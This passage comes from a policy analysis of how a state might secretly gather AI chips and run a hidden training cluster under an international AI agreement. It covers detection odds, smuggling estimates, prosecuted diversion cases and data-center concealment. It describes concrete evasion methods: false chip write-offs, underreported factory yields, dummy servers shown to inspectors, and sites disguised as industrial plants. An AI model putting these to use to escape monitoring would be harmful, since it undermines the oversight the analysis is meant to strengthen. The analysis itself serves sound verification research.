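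The simulation assumes that the inputs are independent. A state that is good at obtaining chips secretly is probably also good at staying hidden, so large clusters and long operating times would tend to occur together. If the two were perfectly correlated, the 90% range would widen to 1.5×10²⁵ to 2.3×10²⁷ FLOP. The number of chips most deserves further research because it accounts for more than half of the uncertainty, while utilization accounts for only about 5%.

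Simulations can make guesses look like measurements, because ten thousand draws make the calculation precise without improving the ranges the analyst chose. The reported results also may not follow from the formulas. Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum chance of detection in their model from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the scenarios with the fastest technological growth. But their formula multiplies the risk by one minus this minimum, so the risk would fall only from 0.90 to 0.85 of its maximum, a reduction of about 6%.

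### Combining signals

Harack and colleagues observe that every verification tool is imperfect, so verifiers usually need several. Suppose a route gives off three independent signals, with yearly detection chances of 20%, 30% and 10%. The cheater escapes for a year only if all three fail:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504

The chance of detection is therefore about 50% in the first year. Over three years it is 1 − 0.504³, or 87%.

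The calculation fails if one cause can defeat several signals at once. Parshall's method, for example, works when the verifier can trust measurements from the power grid. A government that controlled the utility could falsify meter readings, substation records and billing data together, so these would amount to a single signal even if an analyst had counted them as three.

Suppose, for example, there is a 40% chance that the cheater has a method that blocks all three signals throughout the project. In the other 60% of cases, the signals work independently, with chances of 33%, 50% and 17%. Each signal has the same average chance as before, but the totals change.

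| Assumption | Detection in one year | Detection in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent signals | 50% | 87% |
| 40% chance that one method blocks all three | 43% | 59% |
| All signals catch the same unskilled cheaters, and no others | 30% | 30% |

The yearly figure falls only slightly in the second row, but the three-year figure falls by 28 percentage points, because more time doesn't help against a cheater who can block everything. In the last row, the best signal catches the careless 30% of cheaters in the first year, and the other signals never catch anyone else. Analysts who multiply yearly chances over a long period therefore need to ask whether a failure to detect came from bad luck, which may change next year, or from the cheater's lasting advantage.

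### False alarms

A signal that catches cheaters will sometimes flag parties that are complying. Suppose 5% of 2,000 parties cheat, and a signal flags half of the cheaters and 5% of everyone else. It flags 50 of the 100 cheaters and 95 of the 1,900 compliant parties, so only 50 of the 145 flagged parties, or about 34%, are cheating.

Adding more signals can make this worse. If each of the three signals in the previous example has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one wrongly flags a compliant party is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. A verifier who acted on any signal would catch about half of the cheaters in a year, but only about 15% of the flagged parties would be guilty. Requiring two signals to agree reduces false alarms but misses more cheaters. If two independent signals each flag half of cheaters and 5% of compliant parties, a party flagged by both has an 84% chance of being a cheater,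 but the verifier catches only a quarter of cheaters.

False alarms are a severe problem when the verifier searches a large population for a few violations. Parshall ran a simple screen on the records of 804 real meters, flagging any whose monthly electricity use rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months. No hidden chips were present, but the screen flagged 17 meters, or about 2%. At that rate it would flag about 20,000 of the 943,000 American commercial buildings that average more than 25 kW. A covert run on 130 sites would add at most 130 to the list. The meters came mostly from campuses, so the rate elsewhere may be quite different. When Parshall also required electricity use to become steadier around the clock, the screen raised only 4 false alarms but missed 46% to 69% of the hidden loads that the first version had caught.

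False-alarm rates can also change after the analyst measures them. In another test, Parshall set a detector to go off about once a day when no AI chips were running. In 3 of 18 combinations of meter, detector setting and season, it went off 7 to 13 times as often as intended, because ordinary electricity use had changed from one week to the next.

### From an anomaly to a case that other governments accept

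A 34% chance of guilt would easily justify sending an inspector to a warehouse but not imposing sanctions. A catalog entry should therefore give both the chance that someone notices an anomaly and the chance that the resulting evidence persuades other governments. If the first is 50% and the second is 40%, there is only a 20% chance that other governments will be persuaded that the state cheated.

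Evidence sometimes convinces only the government that collected it. For example, an intelligence agency may refuse to show an intercepted message because that would reveal how it intercepts communications. Baker and colleagues list ambiguous findings and attribution among the broader problems of verification, separate from the individual mechanisms.

Commercial satellites have made some evidence easier to share. Good Authority, a political science website, describes how outside groups use commercial images to reveal covert activities, which leaves governments to decide whether and when to disclose what they know. Its examples include images of Chinese missile silos. Silos can be recognized by their appearance, but a picture of a data center doesn't show what its chips are computing.

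Gan cites a US government assessment of the START nuclear treaty that distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation was strategically important, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan's model simplifies this by assuming that every finding is true and public, so an analyst who uses its formula should count only findings that would persuade others in time for a response.

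### When would a state cheat?

Parshall takes a simple rule from a 1996 textbook by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty. A rational party cheats only if the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty, which means that

P(caught) < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain and the penalty are equal, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is three times the penalty, the chance must be 75%.

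Gan's example applies the same rule to specific numbers. A country gets a value of 2.5 from mutual compliance, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and resumes the race. The gain from cheating is 0.7 and the penalty for being caught is 1.5, so cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection exceeds 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. Monitoring can therefore deter a country even if it would have a 68% chance of getting away with cheating. Cutting that chance to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which in this example would cost the parties more than cooperation is worth to them. The most monitoring that both would pay for gives a detection chance of about 49% at the start of the agreement.

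To choose between routes, the cheater also subtracts what each one costs:

expected value = (1 − P) × gain − P × penalty − cost

Suppose the penalty is 60 units. A slow route has a gain of 30, a 10% chance of detection and a cost of 5, so its expected value is 27 − 6 − 5 = 16. A fast route has a gain of 100, a 40% chance of detection and a cost of 10, so its expected value is 60 − 24 − 10 = 26. The cheater prefers the fast route even though it is four times as likely to be detected.

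This rule may predict a state's behavior poorly. The state acts on its own estimate of the chance of detection, which could be far from the verifier's. Its leaders may doubt that anyone would impose the penalty, or they may expect to have left office by then. The people who gain from a secret project, such as the heads of a military agency, may not suffer under sanctions. Allison and Herzog point out that security fears, domestic politics and status also drive decisions to seek nuclear weapons, and that their model omits most of these factors.

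The most serious difficulty for an AI agreement is fear that the rival is cheating. The rule compares cheating with compliance but assumes that the other side complies. In Gan's example, a country that waits while its rival advances gets a payoff of only 0.6, compared with 1.0 in an open race. A leader convinced that the rival is already cheating will therefore cheat too, even if detection is certain. In this case, more monitoring helps only if it also reassures the leader that the rival is complying.

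### How estimates age

Allison and Herzog's framework shows how quickly an estimate of detectability can become outdated. They compare proliferation-enabling technologies, which make it easier to build a weapon in secret, with detection-enhancing technologies such as better satellites and data analysis. Each side gets a score, and the difference is the Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

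P is the evader's score, which is 20 in 2025, and D is the detector's, which is 50, so the index starts at −30. The evader's score rises smoothly toward a ceiling of 120, because commercial demand drives steady improvement in general-purpose tools such as AI models. The detector's score rises in occasional steps, because governments have tended to upgrade monitoring after a crisis. For example, the discovery of Iraq's nuclear program in 1991 led to broader inspection rights for the IAEA.

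The model converts the index into a chance of detection:

P(detection) = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The chance of detection is about 98% when the detector leads by 10 points, 55% when the scores are equal, and 12% when the evader leads by 10 points. An estimate made shortly before the evader catches up could therefore be badly wrong a year or two later. The drop is this steep because Allison and Herzog chose a value of 0.4, so real detection might decline more gradually.

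They simulate three speeds of improvement for the evader. For each, they compare two modest detector upgrades in years 3 and 7 with a "moonshot" of three larger ones in years 1, 3 and 6. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years, assuming 0.05 attempts per year. The dates when the evader takes the lead follow from the model's growth formula.

| Doubling time of evader's technology | Evader leads from, modest upgrades | Undetected attempts | Evader leads from, moonshot | Undetected attempts |
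|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | Year 6.3 | 0.17 | Not within ten years | 0.003 |
| 25 months | Year 4.4 | 0.26 | Year 7.2 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | Year 1.1 | 0.40 | Year 1.4 | 0.39 |

In the fastest case, the moonshot delays the evader's lead by only about four months, so it hardly reduces the risk. More states may also try to cheat if they see detection falling behind, which would raise the last row's figure with modest upgrades from 0.40 to 1.44. Allison and Herzog present the index as a way to structure the analysis rather than as a forecast, and its scores are not measurements. They modeled secret nuclear weapons programs, so the index applies to AI agreements by analogy.

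Estimates can also become outdated when monitoring stays the same. In Gan's model, compute keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that secretly resumes development catches up with the frozen leader. The response window shrinks from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. If monitoring continues at 0.032 findings per month, the chance of a finding within the window falls from 32% to 24% and then to 17%. An entry that still listed 32% after two years would overstate detectability by a factor of nearly two.

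## How many chips could a cheater keep out of the count?

A hidden cluster needs chips that are missing from the verifier's register. Epoch AI's figures imply the world had roughly 20 million H100e of AI chips at the end of 2025. If the parties to the MIRI draft missed 1% of that stock during the 120-day registration period, 200,000 H100e would be left off the register. That is twice the number needed for a month-long training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

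A state can keep chips out of the count in five ways. It can buy them before the agreement and hide them, omit them from a declaration or falsely report them as scrapped, divert them after a sale, manufacture them secretly, or build a cluster from gaming hardware that the register doesn't cover. Only diversion has left much evidence, because smugglers have been evading the restrictions that the United States imposed in October 2022 on sales of advanced AI chips to China.

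### Stockpiles and false declarations

A state can legally buy chips before an agreement takes effect, so it pays ordinary prices to stockpile them. The servers in the largest smuggling case on Epoch AI's list cost about $17,700 per H100e, a price that reflects newer chips, which give more computing power per dollar than the H100. At that price, 100,000 H100e would cost about $1.8 billion. A state would probably have time to order and receive the chips during treaty negotiations.

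Each chip purchase leaves records with the chipmaker, the server builder, the shipper and the banks. If the chips come from abroad, the buyer's government can't easily alter those records. A verifier can add up how many chips the makers sold into a country and compare the total with what the country declared, so the point of sale is the best place to detect an undeclared stockpile.

This comparison works badly once chips have changed hands. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that US export officials had no reliable way to know where exported chips were supposed to be. It proposed a registry in which owners would report every chip they resold, destroyed or lost. A registry that had run for several years before a treaty would leave much less room for stockpiling than one started at signing, which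 would inherit every gap in the old sales records.

False declarations are cheaper still, because the cheater already has the chips. A state could report working chips as broken, and the verifier couldn't easily contradict this, since nobody knows exactly how fast AI chips fail. CNAS cites failures of about 28% a year among the processors of an older supercomputer, Titan, while the manufacturer's specification for Nvidia's A100 chip implies 0.92%. CNAS's own rough estimate for A100s in heavy use is 5%. If a state had declared a million chips and 1% failed each year, reporting a 5% failure rate would let it remove 40,000 working chips from the register every year.

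To catch working chips falsely reported as dead, a verifier could accept a write-off only when the owner hands over the dead chip with a legible identity number. It could also compare failure rates between owners of the same chip model. Repair technicians would know if working chips were leaving the building.

### Estimates of chip smuggling

A chip can also disappear between the buyer in the seller's records and its final location. In 2023, when little smuggling had come to light, *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated how much was possible by two methods. In the first, many shell companies place small orders with distributors. This could bring 1,500 Nvidia chips into China in 2025, though the extra costs would reduce the performance smugglers got for their money by 20%. In the second, a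 few working cloud companies serve as fronts, order in bulk from Nvidia or server builders, and send most of the hardware on to China. This could yield 14,000 chips and reduce performance for the money by 3%.

After allowing for practical difficulties, they estimated 5,500 chips of all makes, assuming that smugglers aimed for large volumes and the United States added no new countermeasures. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, about 50 times as many and well above the top of the earlier range. They were right, however, that smugglers would get the most chips through bulk orders by companies that looked like real customers.

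CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) simulated the same two methods for 2024, using order sizes and other details from press reports. As a check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who gave stock figures claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. That was close to the simulation's median of 140,000 chips, although CNAS called the listing data patchy and probably unreliable.

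Epoch AI published the most thorough estimate in April 2026. It calculated the total twice, once from evidence of chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and once from evidence of sales inside China. For the first, it compiled public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for 89% of this. One involves about 141,000 H100e in servers from the American company Super Micro. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites, it found only about 86,000, and Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100e.

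These are allegations, so the model discounts them. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and that possibly none of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It then reduces the total by about another 20% for errors in the reporting.

The last step accounts for undiscovered smuggling by dividing the discounted total by the share of smuggling that investigators have found. That share is unknown, so Epoch AI used detection rates for other crimes that records can later expose, citing 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Its median assumption is 25%. It gives the 90% range as 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote.

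The estimate depends largely on what share of all smuggling investigators have found. If 150,000 of the documented H100e reached China and investigators have found a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 600,000. The total would be 1.5 million if they have found a tenth, and about 190,000 if they have found four fifths.

For its second calculation, Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024 it used 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It assumed that about 82% of chips pass through middlemen, and raised the result to include buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median was 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the diversion evidence. Epoch AI then blended the simulated results, giving more weight to diversion, and got a combined median of 660,000.

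The agreement between the two figures is weaker support than it seems, because both rely on journalists' investigations of the same trade, some of the same chips probably appear in both, and the ranges for sellers come mostly from CNAS. A single case can also change such estimates considerably. The newsletter ChinaTalk ran its own simulation for *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Super Micro charges became public.

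| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird (forecast) | 2025 | 5,500 chips | 150 to 200,000 |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

None of these figures includes chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

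### How the smugglers deceived inspectors

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw and two other men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed it would use them itself. It then had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. Assuming Epoch AI's mix of chips for the case, that $510 million worth is about 29,000 H100e, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months.

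Prosecutors allege that the group prepared thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones, to show inspectors. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, after the real equipment had allegedly gone. Some of the dummies then reappeared, with new serial-number stickers, at an inspection by the US Commerce Department. One of the accused, Ting-Wei Sun, allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as a law firm's assistant.

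Counting boxes and reading labels is therefore not enough. Inspectors who had switched on a random sample of servers and checked the identity of the chips inside would have quickly found the dummies. The case also shows how hard it is to deceive an inspection without leaving evidence, since security cameras recorded the preparations. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts and that Liaw denies the charges.

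On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, to the case. They allege that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed, helped arrange their shipment to China and used front companies to conceal the orders (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). Epoch AI's total treats Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases with different suppliers. If some of Megaspeed's missing chips came from the Super Micro scheme, the total counts them twice.

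Smaller cases left different kinds of evidence. In Houston, a company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes false shipping papers and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. People charged in a related scheme allegedly labeled the chips with an invented brand name. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors in Florida say one group shipped 400 A100s to China, but law enforcement stopped its attempts to send ten supercomputers and 50 H200s.

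People inside the supply chain can help a smuggler too. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and described a senior manager at Nvidia as the central figure. The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers reached China. A verifier that relies on a chipmaker's sales records would need to check them against other records, such as those of shippers and customs.

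In the case closest to state cheating, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, a Californian, in October 2026 on suspicion of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers. An FBI official alleged that the buyer was the Chinese government, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026).

### Would a treaty make cheating easier or harder?

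Nearly all of this evidence concerns companies and middlemen who evade one country's rules for profit. A state that broke a treaty would control much of the evidence against it and could refuse to extradite anyone. Reporters and researchers have found many smugglers through the listings they post to attract customers, but a state would not need to advertise. The seller-based half of Epoch AI's method would miss a government that bought chips for its own use.

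The verifier would also be stronger under a treaty. American officials cannot walk into a Chinese data center to look for smuggled chips, but treaty inspectors could. Malaysia, Singapore and other transit countries would have their own duty to prevent diversion if they joined. At present, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security does most of the work, and its whole budget was $191 million in 2025. CNAS calculated that the smugglers in just three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit, more than twice the bureau's annual export enforcement budget of $55 million. A 25% detection rate by so small an agency is weak evidence of what a well-funded inspectorate could achieve.

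The smuggling totals also don't measure how many chips would be missing from a treaty register, because a Chinese government that joined an agreement could declare the smuggled chips. If it did not, inspectors in Southeast Asia might find tens of thousands of chips missing without being able to tell who had them. Chips smuggled before the agreement would suit a cheating state well, because no sales record connects them to that state.

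I expect these differences to favor the verifier for chips sold after the agreement begins, because every sale can be registered immediately, and to favor the cheater for chips already in circulation.

### Undeclared production

New chips are easier to count than old ones because their production passes through a few bottlenecks. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. TSMC dominates the fabrication of advanced chips, and Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants can support the process used for most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep a chip from sitting idle.

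Inspectors could count at each of these points. The MIRI team suggests cameras and spot checks in the factories, where inspectors would compare the number of components from one stage of production to the next and check that workers destroyed defective parts. To avoid the inspectors, a state would have to build a secret factory and supply it with machines, materials and skilled engineers. This would be slow and very expensive, and the machines' suppliers would know who had bought them.

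China's own chip industry makes the bottlenecks less effective. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have supplied about 904,000 H100e (range 560,000 to 1.1 million), twice its estimate for smuggled chips. Two Huawei chip models account for roughly 700,000 of that. Some of Huawei's chips came from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and others from TSMC, which was under US investigation over them in 2025, according to CNAS. The TSMC chips suggest that controls can fail even at a well-known bottleneck.

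A state with its own chip factories could hide chips without building a secret factory, by underreporting what the known ones produce. Many chips on each silicon wafer don't work, and the share that do is called the yield. Suppose a factory makes a million chips a year and 45% of them work. If it reported a yield of 40%, it could remove 50,000 working chips a year without using more wafers. The hidden chips would still need memory, so inspectors could compare the factory's output with deliveries of high-bandwidth memory, though that check would be much weaker if the state also made its own memory.

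Hidden domestic chips may be less useful than their rated speed suggests. ChinaTalk calls it an open question how well Huawei's hardware and software perform in practice.

### Gaming hardware

Gaming cards use chips similar to those in data centers, and anyone can buy the cards in stores. If each card were a sixth as fast as an H100, a cheater would need 60,000 cards to match 10,000 H100e. The cards would also need modification, and they would communicate with each other more slowly than data center chips, so a large training run would waste more of their capacity.

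The MIRI team considers this method especially easy to detect. Distributors would notice an order for tens of thousands of cards, and a verifier could require them to report bulk sales. Small purchases through many stores would be less visible but would involve more people. The method is more useful for adding to a hidden cluster than for building one, unless developers learn to train large models efficiently on these cards.

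### Checking where chips are

Once chips are on a register, the verifier has to confirm that they stay where their owners say they are. CNAS calculated that inspectors would have to check a random one in every 2,000 registered chips each year to have 90% confidence of noticing within six months that at least 10,000 had disappeared. That is about 500 inspections a year for a million chips and 10,000 for 20 million. CNAS estimated that a program with up to 5,000 inspections a year would cost $11 million to $12 million annually. Letting owners mail in the selected chips helps keep the cost down.

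Having selected chips mailed to inspectors works for export controls because a smuggler would struggle to get a chip out of China before the deadline. A treaty party could keep its hidden chips a short drive from the declared site and return any that inspectors asked for. The verifier would need to visit without notice or inspect chips the same day it selects them. Random inspection would also miss chips that were never registered.

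Remote checks are cheaper. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes one that measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server at a known location. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds round trip can be no more than 500 kilometers away. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The check depends on keeping the chip's identity key secret, since another device with the same key could answer in its place.

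This is precise enough to show that a chip in Malaysia hasn't moved to China. It is much less useful against a state that moves chips between two sites on its own territory. A 50-kilometer move changes the round trip by about half a millisecond, which ordinary variation in network traffic could hide. The method also reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, as Avellar notes. A chip that never connects to the network can't respond, but if the chip is registered, the lack of a response is at least a reason to send an inspector.

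Avellar recommends starting with delay measurements and using video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, and AI can now generate a convincing feed of a room that doesn't exist. Checking who owns a customer can stop some front companies before a sale, but it doesn't show what happens to the chips afterward.

### How many chips would escape?

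The MIRI team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring under its draft agreement, though it acknowledges that nobody knows. That is 0.05% to 2.5% of a world stock of 20 million H100e. The low end seems very optimistic because verifiers would have to account for 99.95% of existing chips, including those already smuggled. The high end is more plausible for a major power that prepares in advance, and it could be too low because the stock has grown since 2025 and the same percentage now represents more chips. A small state would have much less to hide because it would have bought fewer chips.

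The width of the range matters for policy because 10,000 H100e would take most of a year to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, while 500,000 working as one cluster would take about six days.

Hidden chips also wear out, and an agreement would make them hard to replace or have repaired by the manufacturer. If 5% failed each year, a hidden stock of 100,000 would fall to about 77,000 after five years. At Titan's failure rate of 28%, about 19,000 would remain. The MIRI team expects wear and continued monitoring to reduce the number of uncounted chips over time.

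Wear is much less of an obstacle to a state that wants a single large run. It could keep the chips in storage and then use them for one month, losing less than 3% of them even at the Titan rate. The verifier therefore has the best chance of finding them at the beginning, before the sales records age and the people who handled the chips move on.

### The catalog entry

The example is a large state that assembles 100,000 H100e outside the register.

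| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule broken | The MIRI draft's requirement to register any cluster above 16 H100e, whatever its use |
| Type of cheater | A state with large chip purchases or its own factories; a company could do this only on a smaller scale |
| Steps | Buy chips early and omit them from the first declaration; add chips through false write-offs, diversion or underreported production; store them until needed |
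| Needs | Cooperative buyers, warehouses and technicians; later, a site with enough power |
| Cost | About $1.8 billion at manufacturers' prices, or $2.7 billion to $3.5 billion at the 50% to 100% markup that Epoch AI gives for smuggled chips; no estimate for secret production |
| Traces | Sales and shipping records; bank transfers; gaps in inventories; unusual failure rates or yields; memory deliveries; informants |
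| Detectability | Diversion by smugglers: about 25% discovered so far, with an assumed range of 10% to 80%. Removal of 10,000 or more registered chips: 90% within six months if random inspections work as planned. A stockpile from before the agreement: no estimate |
| Payoff | A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 times the limit, in about 29 days if the chips work as one cluster |
| Confidence | Moderate for the cost of buying chips; low for the smuggling totals, which could be wrong by a factor of two or three; very low for what a state could hide |

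## Could a secret data center stay hidden?

A state that has kept 100,000 H100e off the register still has to run them somewhere. The chips need a great deal of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat that has to leave the building. How hard the site is to hide depends largely on how much power it draws and how much heat it releases.

### Power and heat

Existing sites show how much electricity current hardware uses. Epoch AI's *Data centers* puts Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, at 946 MW and 1.112 million H100e, or 0.85 kW per H100e. This power figure covers only the servers and the equipment that connects them. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, uses 1.27 kW per H100e. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW and 81,000 H100e, or 2.1 kW per H100e. The table applies these rates to three cluster sizes.

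| Hardware like that at | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 8.5 MW | 85 MW | 850 MW |
| New Carlisle | 13 MW | 127 MW | 1,270 MW |
| Horinger | 21 MW | 210 MW | 2,100 MW |

Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that cooling and electrical losses add 20% to 40% to the hardware's power draw. A site with 100,000 H100e would therefore need 100 to 120 MW in total if it used the same hardware as Colossus 2, and 250 to 290 MW if it used Huawei's chips. A state that depends on Chinese chips thus has about two and a half times as much power and heat to hide.

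A smaller secret data center would use no more electricity than some ordinary industrial sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Some reach 500 MW. A site with 10,000 H100e would use much less than the average mine, and one with 100,000 would not stand out among the larger mines. A million H100e would need at least 1,000 MW, nearly a tenth of New York City's peak demand. Few places use that much apart from the largest AI data centers and aluminum smelters.

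### The traces a site leaves

Construction happens outdoors and takes a long time, and anyone who can buy satellite images can watch it. Epoch AI's analysts dated the start of land clearing at Horinger to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025, 20 months later. Commercial satellites together could photograph every place on Earth every few hours, according to a calculation by Igor Morić of Princeton University in Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. A state that builds a new site has to keep it secret for about two years before it can train a model there, though the training itself may take only a month.

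A state can shorten that period by converting a factory or warehouse. Building on a military base keeps outsiders away, but satellites can still photograph the work, though not the interior once the roof is on.

A large site also needs a substation, and often its own generators, which usually stand outdoors. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, xAI had permits for 15 gas turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The local utility would also know about a new load of 100 MW, though a cheating government may control the utility's records. A smelter or a cryptocurrency mine would explain the substation and the constant demand. Military sites may have their own power supply. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval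 reactors, each with an electrical output in the tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

Waste heat is the best clue for finding a data center by satellite, because large sites need cooling equipment outside the building. The larger the site, the more distinctive this equipment looks. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100e would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters and need cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so this one would look unusual. A site with 1,000 H100e would need air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 would fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

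An industrial plant that already gives off heat would provide cover for a larger site. Some commercial designs are hard to recognize even though nobody meant to hide them. Epoch AI found that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

Thermal satellites measure the heat that buildings give off. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises images with a resolution of 3.5 meters that show when a site has started running. Such images would help an analyst who already suspects a particular building, but they would be less useful for finding an unknown data center because many factories are warm as well.

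Equipment makers would learn about part of the project from the orders they receive. A state that disguised the data center as an industrial plant could explain orders for transformers and chillers, but not for the fast network switches that join AI chips into a cluster. One published design for 8,192 chips uses 292 of these switches. A verifier could ask manufacturers to report large orders, although a state could claim the switches were for its declared data centers or buy them from its own companies.

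Outside network links matter less for a single site, because nearly all of its traffic stays inside the building and couriers could bring in the training data on drives. Intelligence agencies might intercept traffic that leaves the site, but a closed military network would make this harder.

A large site also needs skilled staff nearby, because some faults require a technician to reseat a connector or clean a cable. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews the simplest verification methods to start using, but they can't say how well either would work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. A military project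 could choose staff with security clearances.

Underground construction hides the building from satellites, but the builders still have to dispose of excavated rock and bring the heat to the surface. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* rates underground sites as much more practical than underwater ones, mainly because technicians can get to the hardware. Underwater sites also need submarine cables, which only about 60 ships in the world can lay, and a verifier could track those ships.

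A state could add decoys to give analysts false leads, or try to mislead the software that sorts satellite images. Verifiers would therefore need people to review the software's results, including a sample of the sites it rejected.

### What outside researchers have found

Epoch AI runs the most developed public effort to map AI data centers. Its analysts usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or databases, then find it in satellite images. They look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation close together. From the number and size of the cooling units they estimate the power that the servers use:

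server power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document implied almost exactly the same figure. Where the analysts had another estimate, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. The method can fail badly if they misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, an impossible figure for a building of that size.

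Epoch AI's map of data centers has grown quickly. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed 13 American sites when the hub launched in November 2025. That month, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that the hub covered about 15% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44% across 86 sites in September 2026. By December 3 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

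Epoch AI acknowledges that its map of data centers, the best public one, may be missing many sites below 100 MW. With the most efficient hardware in the table above, a 100 MW site could hold roughly 90,000 H100e. A cheater could therefore fit nearly the whole example cluster into one site that the map might omit.

These successes are weak evidence of how well the same methods would find a concealed site. The owners of commercial data centers announce them, apply for permits and talk to reporters, and Epoch AI usually starts from such information. It learned of Amazon's sites in Mississippi from the New York Times, for example. Even Horinger, in a country that publishes much less, had an official groundbreaking ceremony. The analysts mostly used satellite images to check and measure places they already had reason to look at.

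The Federation of American Scientists, which studies the use of satellite images in arms control, says the images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch but recommends them for following construction at a known site. In April 2025, a developer in the United Arab Emirates announced that the steel structure of its new data center was complete, but images from the same month showed that the foundations were still unfinished.

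Automated searches have the same limitation. An image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test set but missed all four smaller ones. The test set included no disguised data centers.

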